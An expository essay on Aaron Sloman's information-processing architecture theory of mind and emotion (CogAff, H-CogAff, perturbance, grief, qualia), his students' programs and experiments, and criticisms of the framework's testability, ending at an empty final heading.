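# Aaron Sloman's influence on cognitive science and the reception of his architecture-based account of mind

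## What Sloman proposed about the architecture of minds

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher who holds that mental states such as emotions depend on the information-processing architecture of the system that has them. An architecture, in his sense, consists of the system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts connect. On this view, we understand fear or grief by asking what kind of system could get into such a state. His students and collaborators built theories and programs on the idea, and critics have complained that his frameworks are too broad to test.

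Sloman took a degree in mathematics and physics at the University of Cape Town, then went to Oxford, where he moved from mathematical logic to philosophy. His 1962 doctoral thesis defended Kant's view that mathematical knowledge neither comes from experience nor holds merely by definition. He was teaching philosophy at the University of Sussex when the vision researcher Max Clowes introduced him to AI in 1969. He spent 1972–73 in Edinburgh and came away convinced that AI was the best way to do philosophy. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, in *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), a volume in his honour, quote him as saying that he learnt more in that year than in any other since he was about four. In 1991 he left Sussex for the University of Birmingham, where he started the Cognition and Affect project ("affect" covers emotions, moods, desires, preferences and the like). The philosopher Margaret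 Boden, a colleague from Sussex, writes in the same volume that he still sees himself as a philosopher first, and his work on emotion supports this, since it starts with a complaint about a word.

### The trouble with "emotion"

*Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) describes how people who study emotion disagree about what it is. Some theorists count surprise as an emotion, while others call it only the violation of an expectation, which can happen to anyone doing mathematics. Some find it obvious that pain is an emotion, while others reply that a person can admit a pin-prick hurt and be unmoved by it. Some hold that an emotion must be felt, yet novelists routinely describe characters who are angry or infatuated without knowing it. Individuals are also inconsistent, calling love an emotion and then agreeing that they love their family but are not in any emotional state at the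 moment.

The ambiguity of the word "emotion" carries over into theories that use it. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, argues that the popular claim that intelligence requires emotions is either trivial or false. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim means only that agents need goals and preferences to act, which nobody doubts. If the word means a state in which one part of a system disrupts another, then intelligence does not require emotions, and they can interfere with sensible decisions.

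Sloman considers several ways to deal with the unclear meaning of "emotion". Scientists could stop talking about emotions, as some behaviourists tried to. They could stipulate a precise definition and ignore how anyone else uses the word, or they could survey usage and estimate how likely people are to apply it in a given case. He prefers to look for a theory of the architecture underlying all the phenomena people call emotions, and to derive new, more precise concepts from it. He had earlier called this the design-based approach, which explains a mental capacity by asking what design could produce it and what requirements that design meets.

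Sloman models his account on chemistry. People talked sensibly about iron and water long before anyone had a theory of atoms. That theory kept and refined their words and added others, such as "isotope". In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) points out that the parallel is limited, because matter has one architecture, whereas there are many kinds of mind, each needing its own family of concepts. A newborn baby, for example, may lack the machinery to feel humiliated, even if it looks distressed when people laugh at it. Whether an animal or machine is in a particular state then becomes a factual question about whether its architecture can support that state and whether its components are now in the right condition. Sloman acknowledges that the answer may be very hard to get.

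Sloman's account may seem circular, because it makes clear concepts depend on a theory that can't be stated without them. He answers that concepts and theory improve together gradually, as they did in physics, where the meanings of "force" and "mass" depend on one another and shift when the theory changes.

Sloman takes a mind to be a virtual machine, so the parts of its architecture need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. A virtual machine, such as a running operating system or chess program, is a system of interacting processes that runs on a physical machine but is described in its own terms. For a chess program, those terms include "checkmate", which is not a term of physics, but Sloman insists that events inside the program really cause other events, including physical ones.

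### The CogAff schema

Sloman developed the CogAff schema as a common way to describe the architectures of different minds so that they could be compared. The schema is a grid of nine kinds of mechanism, which he gets by combining two ways of dividing up the mind.

The columns come from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who separated perception, central processing and action into three "towers". The rows are layers of processing, which Sloman thinks evolved at different times.

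The reactive layer is the lowest. Its mechanisms respond directly to conditions, without representing and comparing alternative courses of action. They can still be complex, because one reaction can trigger another or change an internal state that alters later reactions. According to Sloman, termites use only such mechanisms to build their mounds, which have air conditioning and nursery chambers.

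The deliberative layer sits above the reactive layer and represents, evaluates and chooses among possible actions, often several steps ahead. This requires two resource-intensive components: a reusable short-term memory for describing situations that do not exist, and a long-term store of generalisations abstract enough to apply to new cases. Some neural networks select an action by having several options compete until the one with the strongest activation wins. Sloman calls these networks only "proto-deliberative" because they cannot construct and compare plans of several steps.

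Sloman accepts that a purely reactive system could in principle produce any behaviour that a deliberative one can, but only if a response to every circumstance had evolved in advance and was stored in the brain. He suspects that, for a creature with human abilities, this would require more time and a larger brain than the physical universe allows, which would explain why deliberation evolved.

The top layer, meta-management, monitors, evaluates and controls the mind's own internal processes. Deliberation creates the need for this layer, because a creature that can plan in several ways has to pick one, notice when it is getting nowhere, and perhaps change how it plans next time. Luc Beaudoin, then Sloman's doctoral student, pointed out this need to him and named the layer.

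The layers also run through the outer columns, perception and action. Detecting a flash of light is simple perception. Seeing that a bridge is rickety is more abstract, and is useful mainly to a creature that can plan whether to cross. Seeing happiness in a face may involve concepts that belong with meta-management. Actions also range in abstractness, from contracting a muscle to greeting a friend.

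A mind need not fill every box in the schema. In Wyatt and colleagues' volume, Boden gives the examples of insects, whose minds are mostly reactive, chimpanzees, whose minds are largely deliberative, and adult humans, who also have extensive meta-management. How the components are connected matters as much as which ones are present. In what Sloman calls an "Omega" architecture, information enters at the bottom, rises to a decision-maker at the top and flows back down into action, following a path shaped roughly like the Greek letter. The schema also allows a much messier arrangement in which all the components run at once and any of them can signal any other.

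Deliberation is too slow for some dangers. Someone who steps on an unstable rock, for example, has no time to consider the options. Sloman therefore adds alarm mechanisms, which are fast reactive mechanisms that can redirect the rest of the system. An alarm mechanism takes inputs from many parts of the architecture and sends signals back to many parts, so it can start a corrective movement, release adrenaline and seize attention all at once. To be quick, this mechanism, which Sloman calls "stupid", has to match patterns instead of reasoning about them. It will therefore make mistakes, although training can improve it.

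Sloman does not claim much precision for the grid, which leaves out many architectures that engineers have designed. In *The SimAgent Toolkit*, the web page for his group's software for building and comparing agent architectures, he also warns that the usual diagram misleadingly separates perception from action. Eyes move constantly to see, and a hand has to move over an object to feel its shape.

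### H-CogAff, the conjecture about humans

H-CogAff is Sloman's conjecture about the architecture of adult humans. It is one instance of the CogAff schema, which does not itself describe any particular species. In H-CogAff, all three layers are active at the same time, and none is in total control. Sloman adds supporting parts, including generators of motives, a long-term associative memory and an attention filter. The filter protects deliberation, which has limited resources, from interruption during urgent or intricate work. Its threshold varies, but a strong enough alarm gets through regardless. He also suggests a store of "personae", shaped by culture, which different settings switch on and off, so that the same person can be a bully in one setting and servile in another.

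The schema and H-CogAff are easy to confuse because their diagrams look alike. Evidence that humans lack some part of H-CogAff would count against the conjecture but not against the schema. Sloman makes a similar distinction between his project and that of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whose book *The Emotion Machine* (2006) overlaps with his ideas. Minsky proposed a theory of the typical human mind, whereas the Birmingham group wanted to map a space of possible minds.

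Sloman bases the conjecture on evolutionary history, the effects of brain damage, what AI researchers have learnt about the limits of different designs, and introspection. As an example of introspection, he says he knows that he compared ways of travelling to a conference before he bought the tickets. He has never presented H-CogAff as finished, and in 2004 he called it "clearly too simple to be taken seriously" as a model of human minds.

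### Primary, secondary and tertiary emotions

Sloman used these layers to replace the word "emotion" with several narrower terms. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and the computer scientist Rosalind Picard had already written about primary and secondary emotions. Sloman linked each class to the machinery it requires and added a third.

Primary emotions, such as being startled or frozen with terror, need only the reactive layer, possibly with an alarm mechanism. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension about a risky plan or relief, also need deliberation. The thought of what might happen is enough to trigger them, even if nothing in view does.

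Sloman added tertiary emotions, such as infatuation, humiliation and thrilled anticipation. They consist of perturbance, a state in which insistent motives or thoughts disrupt, or tend to disrupt, control of attention. Because the tendency is enough, an emotion can last while it lies dormant. A person may work undisturbed for an hour and still be grieving, because the next reminder could overwhelm them. Sloman argues that perturbance also depends on meta-management, since only a creature with some control over its own attention can lose that control. He regards even this threefold division as somewhat superficial because it ignores how emotions unfold over time. A flash of anger, for example, is very different from years of brooding jealousy.

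H-CogAff has no box labelled "emotion". In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005) expect human-like emotions in robots to emerge from the interaction of many mechanisms that serve other purposes. Sloman had argued along these lines with Monica Croucher as early as 1981. He uses this view to answer Damasio, who observed that certain damage to the frontal lobes removes some emotions and also severely impairs people's ability to manage their lives. Damasio concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman thinks this is a fallacy, since the damage may have disabled a mechanism on which both depend. He draws an analogy with a computer that runs many programs at once and sometimes "thrashes", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would end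 both the thrashing and the benefits of multitasking, but it would not show that a good operating system needs a thrashing mechanism.

Sloman compares the fear of a human and a rabbit in the path of a wildebeest stampede, and writes that the human's fear can have complexities that the rabbit's cannot. He does not analyze the case layer by layer, but his definitions make it possible to do so. The rabbit's fear is a primary emotion and requires perception, reactive mechanisms and an alarm. The noise and movement match a pattern, which triggers the alarm, and the rabbit bolts. It may even "choose" between two directions, if that only means that one impulse overrides the other.

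The human has all of that too, and may be running before any thought occurs. But with a deliberative layer she can also work out that the herd will reach the trees before she does, weigh climbing against hiding, and dread an outcome that has not happened yet. Her fear is now a secondary emotion as well. Suppose she then notices that she is panicking and tries to fix her mind on the nearest tree, while the thought of being trampled keeps forcing its way back. That struggle requires meta-management, and it makes her fear tertiary. Someone watching from a hill might see only two animals running away. (If rabbits turn out to have some capacity for deliberation, the account of their fear will have to change; Sloman treats the question of which animals have which layers as an empirical one.)

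Sloman sees no reason to expect the fear of insects, rabbits and people to share a common ingredient in the way that all oxides contain oxygen. He allows that one could still define fear for any architecture, as a state in which mechanisms detect a need to avoid, escape or prevent some harm.

### Deep and shallow models

Sloman uses the same reasoning to criticise much work on artificial emotion. A programmer can list the conditions under which people become angry and what angry people do, then write a component that tests for the conditions, changes a variable named "angry" from 0 to 1, and produces the behaviour. Sloman calls such a model shallow because the relation between its inputs and outputs is fairly simple, and the variable's name implies more than the mechanism provides. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had mocked the same habit long before, in colleagues who named their procedures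 "plan" and "learn".

A deep model explains emotional states with an architecture that also explains much else. Dean Petters, a former student of Sloman's and an editor of Wyatt and colleagues' volume, says that a deep model comes from trying to explain a much broader set of phenomena than a shallow model covers, and that this leaves less room for arbitrary choices about what an emotion is. For Sloman, the broader set covers infants, people with brain damage and other species, as well as the healthy adults whom psychologists usually have in mind.

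Sloman does not object to shallow models that have a modest and openly stated purpose. They can make a computer game more entertaining, and building an inadequate model often shows the builder what a better one would need. He wrote one himself, in which simulated robots move about and become glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and used it to teach students to program.

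## Theories developed by his students and collaborators

Sloman had argued since 1981 that a mind needs ways of generating motives and of deciding which deserve attention. His doctoral students at Birmingham, Luc Beaudoin and Ian Wright, worked out much of how a mind might do this. *Computational Modelling of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) describes the problem as coping simultaneously with goals, desires and preferences that may be unrelated and at different stages of processing. Ron Chrisley, a co-author of Sloman's, and Matthias Scheutz, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, took up Sloman's idea that a mind is a virtual machine.

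### Beaudoin's theory of goal processing

Beaudoin's 1994 thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, is about how an agent with many motives and little time decides what to think about. Beaudoin and Sloman had already picked a test case in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), a robot nursemaid in charge of several babies. Wright later used this scenario in a program called MINDER.

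If the nursemaid is feeding one baby when another crawls towards a staircase, a reactive mechanism called the motive generator detects the danger and produces a motive to move the second baby. Another fast mechanism gives the motive a degree of insistence, or power to interrupt, which the attention filter compares with its current threshold. If the insistence is too low, the nursemaid goes on feeding and never considers the motive. Otherwise, she deliberates about its importance, which depends on the consequences of neglecting it, and its urgency, which depends on how the harm from waiting grows with time. She can then act at once, postpone the matter or reject it.

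Importance and urgency are therefore assessed twice, first as a rough guess built into the motive's insistence and later as a considered judgement. The guess has to be rough because a filter that deliberated about each motive would use up the resource it protects, so some mistakes are unavoidable. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) gives the example of a hungry agent under attack, whose raised threshold may keep it from noticing its own motive to approach a rare source of food. The opposite mistake is a motive that keeps interrupting after the agent has considered and rejected it, such as attraction to someone when pursuing them would violate the agent's principles.

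Sloman had already proposed insistence and the filter. Beaudoin added a much more detailed account of what goals are and how they differ. Insistence, for example, is separate from intensity, the strength with which a motive drives behaviour once the agent has adopted it. A tune stuck in someone's head can be highly insistent but have no importance, urgency or intensity.

Beaudoin also introduced the word "perturbance" for what Sloman and Monica Croucher had called "emotion", hoping that researchers would stop arguing about what "emotion" ought to mean. Beaudoin then left the field for a time, and Sloman began to call the same state "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin and colleagues went back to "perturbance" in 2020, and they also prefer the term "alarms" to Sloman's "primary emotions".

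The theory descends from a 1967 proposal by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, that emotions interrupt a central processor that does roughly one thing at a time. Beaudoin and colleagues allow more parallel processing, so a motive can disturb thought without stopping it. Someone worried about a sick parent may keep working on a tax return, but more slowly, because the worry takes up some of the capacity the task needs. Perturbance also includes the tendency to disrupt thought, which Simon's theory left out. This broader definition covers more of ordinary life but makes it harder to say which distracted states are not perturbances.

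### Learning, intrusive thoughts and sleep

In his later work on learning, Beaudoin asked how the brain selects what to keep in memory, since people cannot memorize something just by resolving to. He proposed that trying to recall something signals to the brain that it matters, which makes it easier to recall next time. Perturbance would then sustain itself through this mechanism. A person in love keeps thinking of the beloved, and each thought strengthens the memories that will prompt the next. The hypothesis fits the well-established finding that repeated recall improves memory, but psychologists knew this long before Beaudoin's proposal, and other explanations of it do not need Sloman's architecture.

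Beaudoin and colleagues also want to change how psychologists study worry, rumination and obsession. The psychologist Edward Watkins had grouped these under the heading "repetitive thought", partly because the term did not commit anyone to a theory. Beaudoin and colleagues see no advantage in this, because an intrusive thought requires a mechanism that generates it, another that lets it interrupt, and some other mental activity for it to interrupt. A researcher who does not specify these mechanisms may lump together useful reflection and fruitless brooding because both repeat. They make a similar complaint about theories that limit emotions to a few hours, since grief and limerence (the early, obsessive phase of romantic love) can last for months without being disorders.

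The part of this work that came closest to an experiment concerns insomnia. In Beaudoin's theory of falling asleep, a control system in the brain responds to what the mind is doing. Insistent motives signal it to delay sleep. Beaudoin thinks that the loose, varied images people report as they drift off, usually considered a by-product of falling asleep, also signal that sleep may proceed. On this theory, deliberately imagining unrelated things should help people fall asleep both by crowding out worries and by imitating the drifting mind. He calls the technique serial diverse imagining, or cognitive shuffling.

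In *Serial Diverse Imagining Task*, Beaudoin, Digdon and colleagues tested the task on 154 university students who complained of overactive minds at bedtime. An app spoke a fairly concrete word every eight seconds, and the student pictured each one until the next. The researchers randomly assigned students to this task, to structured problem-solving (setting aside time earlier in the day to write about their worries), or to both. The students answered questionnaires at the start and again after a week, a month or both. Arousal before sleep and effort to sleep fell, and sleep quality improved. The effects were large (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation is associated with the change over time, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71), even though the students' sleep habits got worse as the term went on. Imagining worked about as well as problem-solving. On a conference poster about the trial,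 Beaudoin and Digdon (2016) add that students who tried both were more likely to rate imagining as more helpful and easier to use.

The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time or from the students' expectations. It also tested only the technique. Any absorbing distraction might have produced the same result, whether or not human minds have motive generators and an attention filter. A better test of the sleep theory would compare unconnected images with equally absorbing images that form a story. Digdon and Beaudoin set out to test both the theory and the treatment in *A Test of the Somnolent Mentation Theory*, but described their results as preliminary. Even a clear success would support H-CogAff only indirectly, since one could accept the theory of sleep and reject the rest.

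There is also some doubt about how much of the technique came from the theory. Beaudoin and his colleagues say that he derived it from the theory, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces it to his college days, when he had trouble sleeping and experimented on himself. Beaudoin also has a financial interest in the technique. In a handout about the trial, Beaudoin, Digdon and colleagues (2016) disclose that he is a director and shareholder of the company that develops the sleep app mySleepButton.

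### The analysis of grief

The best-known application of perturbance is to bereavement. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, started from what grieving people had said about their experience and asked what kind of architecture could produce it.

In Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin's explanation of grief, living with someone we love gradually builds an attachment structure, a large collection of expectations, plans, preferences and motive generators that concern that person. It is spread across the whole architecture, so the mind can't switch it off in any one place. When that person dies, the mourner believes the news, but the structure goes on producing motives to phone, to share a joke, or to have said something different last week. Because the person mattered so much, these motives are highly insistent. They get past the filter and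 swamp deliberation, which can handle only a little at a time. The mourner may decide to think about something else, but the thoughts return because meta-management has little control over how insistent a motive is.

Grief ends, or at least eases, as the mind dismantles the structure. Wright and colleagues call this "an extended process of cognitive reorganization". In a recent restatement, *What Is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin compares it to moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. A driver learns the new rule in a moment, but the habits built on the old one take much longer to change. The reorganisation also requires the mourner to think about the dead person, which helps keep the motives insistent.

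The journal printed the paper with three commentaries. The philosopher Dan Lloyd objected that an account of motives, filters and interruptions leaves out how grief feels. Wright and colleagues had expected this objection and had set the question of conscious experience aside. Lloyd thought they had conceded too much, because the mourners were reporting experiences and the theory explained much of what they reported. It had not explained the pain, but he suggested how the architecture might account for that too. Pain normally prompts a plan to remove its cause. In grief, a very insistent motive meets "a vacuum where a plan should be", because nothing can bring the person back. Lloyd proposed that this breakdown is the pain, though he knew that a traditional critic would still not accept it.

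Boden, in a commentary that Beaudoin reprints in *More about the Significance of Mental Perturbance*, defended the decision to leave consciousness out. She pointed out that mourners describe their grief largely in terms of lost control, and that psychologists routinely study the mind without first settling what consciousness is. She represented the authors less accurately when she credited them with saying that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system. In Sloman's view, perturbance is a side effect of mechanisms that are essential.

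The sharpest criticism came from two psychologists, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996). They admired the treatment of grief but called the architecture "quite speculative" and noted that it was less fully formalised and implemented than those of other AI researchers. They also warned against reducing perturbance to a disturbance of attention, since an emotion involves what a person wants as well as what they attend to. Finally, they argued that grief is not only a matter of cognitive reorganisation and may have other affective and motivational functions that the paper had neglected.

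In their *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright and colleagues claimed that, in a suitable architecture, information-processing states can have all the causal powers that a state like pain requires. They admitted that this was not obvious and left its defence for "another occasion". They also accepted that their architecture would have to accommodate the further suffering of someone who discovers that nothing can be done. Their reply only promises an answer to the objection about feeling, because a critic can grant that some state inside a machine does everything pain does and still ask whether the machine feels pain.

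Wright returned to the problem in his 1997 thesis. He proposed that minds distribute something like an internal currency among their processes, rewarding those that lead to success, and that some pleasure and displeasure consists in the mind's monitoring of these gains and losses. This let the theory distinguish good feelings from bad, which perturbance alone does not do, since joy and despair can be equally distracting. It still did not explain why the monitoring should feel like anything.

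### Qualia in a virtual machine

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a burn hurts. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Chrisley tried to explain them by asking what would happen inside a machine that could observe its own processing.

A perceiver goes through many internal states between light reaching its eyes and the judgement that there is an apple on the table. Most animals presumably use such states without noticing them. A system with meta-management can monitor some of them and form concepts for the different kinds. But each individual develops these concepts from its own states, and they refer to whatever states trigger them in that individual. Sloman and Chrisley call such concepts "causally indexical", a term from the philosopher John Campbell. A simpler example is "within reach", which picks out different things for a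 child and for a tall adult. The problem is worse with concepts for inner states, because two individuals cannot compare their states directly to check whether their concepts match, so a machine with such concepts would know something about itself that it could not fully communicate to anyone else.

Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Architectural Requirements for Consciousness*, define qualia as the properties of a virtual machine's states that lead the machine to believe it has experiences that are directly known, private, impossible to put into words, and intrinsic. Intrinsic here means that the experiences are what they are regardless of their relations to anything else. Part of explaining qualia is explaining these beliefs, which need not be true.

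One objection is that qualia do not exist, which is usually inferred from Daniel Dennett's argument that nothing has the properties attributed to them. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) reject this inference. People can refer to something while holding false beliefs about it, as they did when they thought whales were fish. Qualia may likewise be real states about which their owners are systematically mistaken. According to a footnote, Sloman played a leading role in the original account, while this later defence is mainly Chrisley's work.

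Lloyd's traditional critic raises the more common objection, from the opposite side. We seem able to imagine a machine that monitors itself, forms these concepts and insists that it has indescribable experiences, while feeling nothing. Sloman and Chrisley can reply that the machine would be able to imagine this too. It would find its inner states quite unlike anything in a technical description of its workings, and might conclude that no such description could capture them. That we find the thought compelling is therefore poor evidence that the theory is missing something. In his 2004 slides *What Kind of Virtual Machine Is Capable of Human Consciousness?*, Sloman adds that a scientist can explain a creature's concepts without sharing them. For example, a biologist can describe a bee's dance in English without being able to express in English what it communicates to other bees.

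This reply weakens the argument from imagination, but it does not establish that qualia are only states of a virtual machine. It explains why a system like us would believe in qualia. Someone who is certain of the pain itself, and not merely of believing in it, will say that this leaves the pain unexplained.

### How a virtual machine can run on a physical one

The account of qualia also relies on Sloman's claim that events in a virtual machine are real causes. If mental states were only a convenient way of describing the brain, identifying qualia with them would mean little. Sloman (1998) had approached this issue in *Supervenience and Implementation* by connecting the philosophical idea of supervenience with the engineering idea of implementation. Philosophers say that the mind supervenes on the brain, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Engineers know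 how to implement a program on a computer, and Sloman thought that implementation could help explain supervenience.

In *Virtual Machines*, Scheutz (2014) adopted this approach and tried to make it precise. Even ordinary computers don't fit the simplest theory of implementation, which would pair each part of the virtual machine with a part of the physical one. An operating system may move a document from one area of memory to another, or split it between memory and disk, while the document stays the same for the person editing it. A spreadsheet can have millions of empty cells without setting aside hardware for each one.

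Scheutz holds that one virtual machine may run on another rather than directly on physical hardware. He wants a formal account of implementation that can relate two such levels even when they contain different kinds of things, by matching how the two systems are organised and how they behave. The account must also restrict which mappings count. Philosophers have long pointed out that if any mapping is allowed, some mapping would make the molecules in a wall count as running a word processor.

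Even a precise account must explain how an event in a virtual machine can cause anything if physical events already have sufficient physical causes. Sloman answers that computers show the two kinds of causation to be compatible. A programmer who traces a crash to a faulty instruction has found a real cause, and correcting the instruction prevents the crash, even though every step in the computer also had a physical cause. Critics can reply that this shows only that such explanations are useful. The analogy also assumes that the brain is the right sort of machine, and no definition of implementation can settle whether it is.

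Beaudoin, Wright, Chrisley and Scheutz had all studied or worked with Sloman, so their theories are good evidence that people close to him found his ideas fruitful, but much weaker evidence that the ideas are true. The theorists often acknowledged this. Wright and colleagues, for example, said they did not claim that their architecture was part of the causal structure of the human mind. The theories also did not bring Sloman's ideas wide acceptance. Beaudoin and colleagues concede that psychologists have largely overlooked perturbance, and they point out that the psychologist Agnes Moors published a theory in 2017 with several of the same starting points, including the need to explain emotional episodes through an architecture, without mentioning Sloman's project.

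## Programs and experiments, and whether the framework can be tested

Beaudoin's theory describes what should happen when a mind has many competing motives but can attend to only a few. Ian Wright built MINDER to see whether the proposed mechanisms would interact that way. MINDER grew from one program into a series in which a simulated nursemaid looks after several babies on her own.

### A nursemaid with too many babies

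Boden describes the program in Wyatt and colleagues' volume. The nursery contains a ditch and a first-aid station, and the babies move around unpredictably. The nursemaid has seven possible motives: feeding a baby, building a protective fence, putting a baby behind an existing fence, moving a baby away from the ditch, lifting a baby out of the ditch for first aid, patrolling the edge, and, if no other motive is active, wandering around the nursery.

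Suppose she is feeding a baby who has not eaten for hours when she sees another about to topple into the ditch. This triggers a motive to move the second baby. Hunger becomes more urgent with time, but a fall is imminent, so the new motive takes priority. She puts the hungry baby back in its cot and goes to the ditch, keeping the motive to feed on hold. Once the second baby is safe, she returns to the hungry one before feeding any baby who ate more recently. If she arrives too late, she has to take the fallen baby to first aid, and the hungry one waits longer.

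As the number of babies grows, the nursemaid's anxieties increase and she does her job less well. Wright and Sloman (1997) report in *MINDER1* that perturbance can emerge from interactions among the program's components. One would expect this from Sloman's theory, since H-CogAff has no component that produces emotion either. However, poor performance under a heavy load is weak evidence of anything like anxiety, because any system that schedules tasks with deadlines will start missing them if it gets enough tasks. The more interesting result is that motives can disturb the control of attention in a program even though all its parts have other functions.

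Wright and Sloman call the program only a "partial realisation" of an architecture for motive processing and attention, and they call its agent "protoemotional". Boden says that Sloman identified several important limitations, only some of which later versions could remove, and that the programs model a very limited part of his theory. For example, the nursemaid cannot worry about what the parents will think of her, because none of her motives concern anyone's opinion.

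*How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (Scheutz, 2004) distinguishes effect models, which reproduce only the outward signs of emotion, from process models, which simulate what happens inside. Scheutz prefers process models and counts Wright's work among them, but he thinks their builders typically do not say what kind of state they have implemented, vary it systematically, or check whether it helps the agent.

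### Simulated anger

Scheutz instead proposes defining an emotional state by the architecture it requires, building agents that can have it, and measuring how well they perform a task as their settings and environment change. The experimenter then does the same with agents that lack the state, and compares the two groups' performance relative to the computing resources they use, because an agent with the state might perform no better than one without it but need much less computation.

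He demonstrated part of this method with agents that had to find food and water among competitors. Half the comparison used "angry" agents, which had one extra component. Whenever such an agent touched another, an alarm mechanism sent a signal to this component, whose output made the agent more likely to fight. The output, O, changed over time according to the equation

dO/dt = O × (gS − d),

where S is the signal from the alarm, g is how strongly the agent responds to it, and d is how quickly its anger fades. Frequent contact makes gS larger than d, and the output grows. Without contact, S is zero and the output decays. This "anger" is therefore a running record of recent encounters, which the agent can keep without remembering any of them individually.

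Scheutz varied how strongly the agents were attracted to water and to one another, and averaged the number of survivors after 10,000 cycles over 40 runs. Few agents survived in either group, with averages no higher than about 3.5. The best result came from angry agents with a low attraction to other agents (10, on a range from 10 to 40) and a moderate attraction to water (30, on a range from 10 to 50). He concluded that the capacity for anger "does prove useful for survival" in such environments.

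The statistics support this conclusion only weakly. Scheutz reports a p-value below 0.09 and calls the result marginally significant, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 it is not significant. The result also concerns the highest point among many combinations of settings, and comparing many combinations makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. The experiment illustrates his method well, but it is poor evidence that anger helps.

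Scheutz also summarises a set of experiments that compared emotional control with deliberation. The deliberative agents had a planner that searched for near-optimal routes, a way of correcting errors while carrying out a plan, and machinery for managing goals. In foraging, survival and object-collection tasks, the simpler, emotionally controlled agents did much better where the environment had little or no structure, provided that the experimenters penalised the planners for deliberating. This condition is reasonable, since thinking takes real animals time and energy. But the outcome then depends partly on the size of the penalty, and a planner would presumably do better in a world regular enough for planning to help.

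These simulations support a modest part of Sloman's account, that a fast reactive mechanism can be worth having even when it is crude. They are much weaker evidence about human emotion. Scheutz had earlier argued in *Agents with or without Emotions?* (2002) that a program may copy a high-level causal pattern, such as disappointment leading to sadness, without recreating the processes that produce it in people. The same caution applies to a number that rises when agents collide. The foraging agent has no way to represent a promise, for example, while a person can be angry about a broken one years later.

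This method also cannot easily assess the emotions that interested Sloman most, because Scheutz asks whether a state is useful, whereas Sloman regards perturbance as a side effect of useful mechanisms. Scheutz accepts that tertiary emotions may be by-products and compares them to a computer that locks up because every process is waiting for a resource that another one holds. An experiment showing that locking up is bad for computers would not disprove this explanation of why it happens. To test the explanation, one would have to vary the underlying mechanisms and see when the disruption appears.

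### SimAgent and its users

Sloman's group developed SimAgent, a toolkit for building and comparing agents, between 1993 and about 2004. It lets a programmer combine different kinds of mechanism, such as symbolic rules and neural networks, in one agent. The rule interpreter runs for a set number of cycles and then pauses, so that several processes can take turns and appear to run at once. An agent's rules can also be stored in the databases they operate on, so the agent can inspect and change its own processing, as meta-management requires.

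Sloman says the SimAgent toolkit is deliberately not tied to any particular architecture, since its purpose is to explore many of them. This makes it useful to people who don't accept his theory, but it also means their success with it is not evidence for the theory. Riccardo Poli used it for an experiment in evolving simulated robots. Brian Logan took it to the University of Nottingham and linked it to a virtual-reality system, and Scheutz used it for teaching and research at the University of Notre Dame.

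The best-documented users outside universities were Jeremy Baxter and Richard Hepplewhite, of the British defence research agency DERA at Malvern. They built simulated army agents with the toolkit and suggested many of its early improvements. Baxter also used meta-management to deal with agents that planned repetitively. This applied a small part of the theory, since Beaudoin had proposed the meta-management layer partly to detect when deliberation is making no progress. However, an engineer could find it useful without believing anything about human emotion.

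Other projects explored other parts of the framework. Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student at Birmingham, used agents that monitor their own processing to detect intruders in computer systems and recover from hostile code. Nick Hawes worked on planning for characters in computer games, which have to act before they have finished planning. In the 1970s, Sloman had already built a vision program called POPEYE, which read words from patterns of dots with some parts missing and others spurious. Several processes worked at once on dots, lines, letters and words, and recognising the word "EXIT" could help the program decide which dots formed a line. Sloman used POPEYE to explore how the layers of perception might cooperate, but the program had no connection to bodily action.

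Sloman and his Birmingham colleagues took part in the European project CoSy (Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants, 2004–2008), which worked with physical robots. One robot handled objects on a table and talked about them with a person. Its components ran in parallel, much like the many mechanisms in H-CogAff, and were organized in groups that each shared a working memory. But the project mainly aimed to make vision, language and movement work together, and its robots did not implement Sloman's account of emotion.

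Sloman himself says that nothing as complex as H-CogAff has been implemented, only various fragments. The fragments come from different programs with different purposes, so no one has seen how they would behave together. This is a serious gap because, in Sloman's theory, the most important human emotions result from interactions across the whole architecture.

### The objection that the framework forbids nothing

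The CogAff schema seems to fit every possible observation, which would mean it can't be used to predict which ones to expect. Any of its nine boxes may be empty, and the others may contain almost any mechanism, connected in almost any way. The connections may also change as an animal develops. Sloman adds that the boundaries between layers are usually fuzzy and that some mechanisms may straddle them. For example, a biologist could fill in the deliberative layer if crows turned out to plan several steps ahead and leave it empty if they didn't, so neither finding would count against the schema.

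H-CogAff is more specific, but it has many adjustable parts. If someone can't stop thinking about a quarrel, very insistent motives or a low filter threshold can explain it. If the same person works calmly all afternoon, the motives may have become less insistent or the threshold may have risen. The person may also still be in a state of perturbance, since a dormant tendency to be distracted is enough. Unless psychologists can measure insistence and the threshold separately from the distraction they are meant to explain, the theory is consistent with both outcomes.

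One could usually answer this sort of worry by running the theory as a program and seeing what it predicts, but no program implements the whole framework. Boden, who is sympathetic to the framework, concedes that Sloman cannot provide one. Castelfranchi and Miceli had made part of this complaint about the architecture behind the analysis of grief. Even a complete program would not remove the difficulty because, as Sloman points out, very different designs can produce the same behaviour.

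### Sloman's reply

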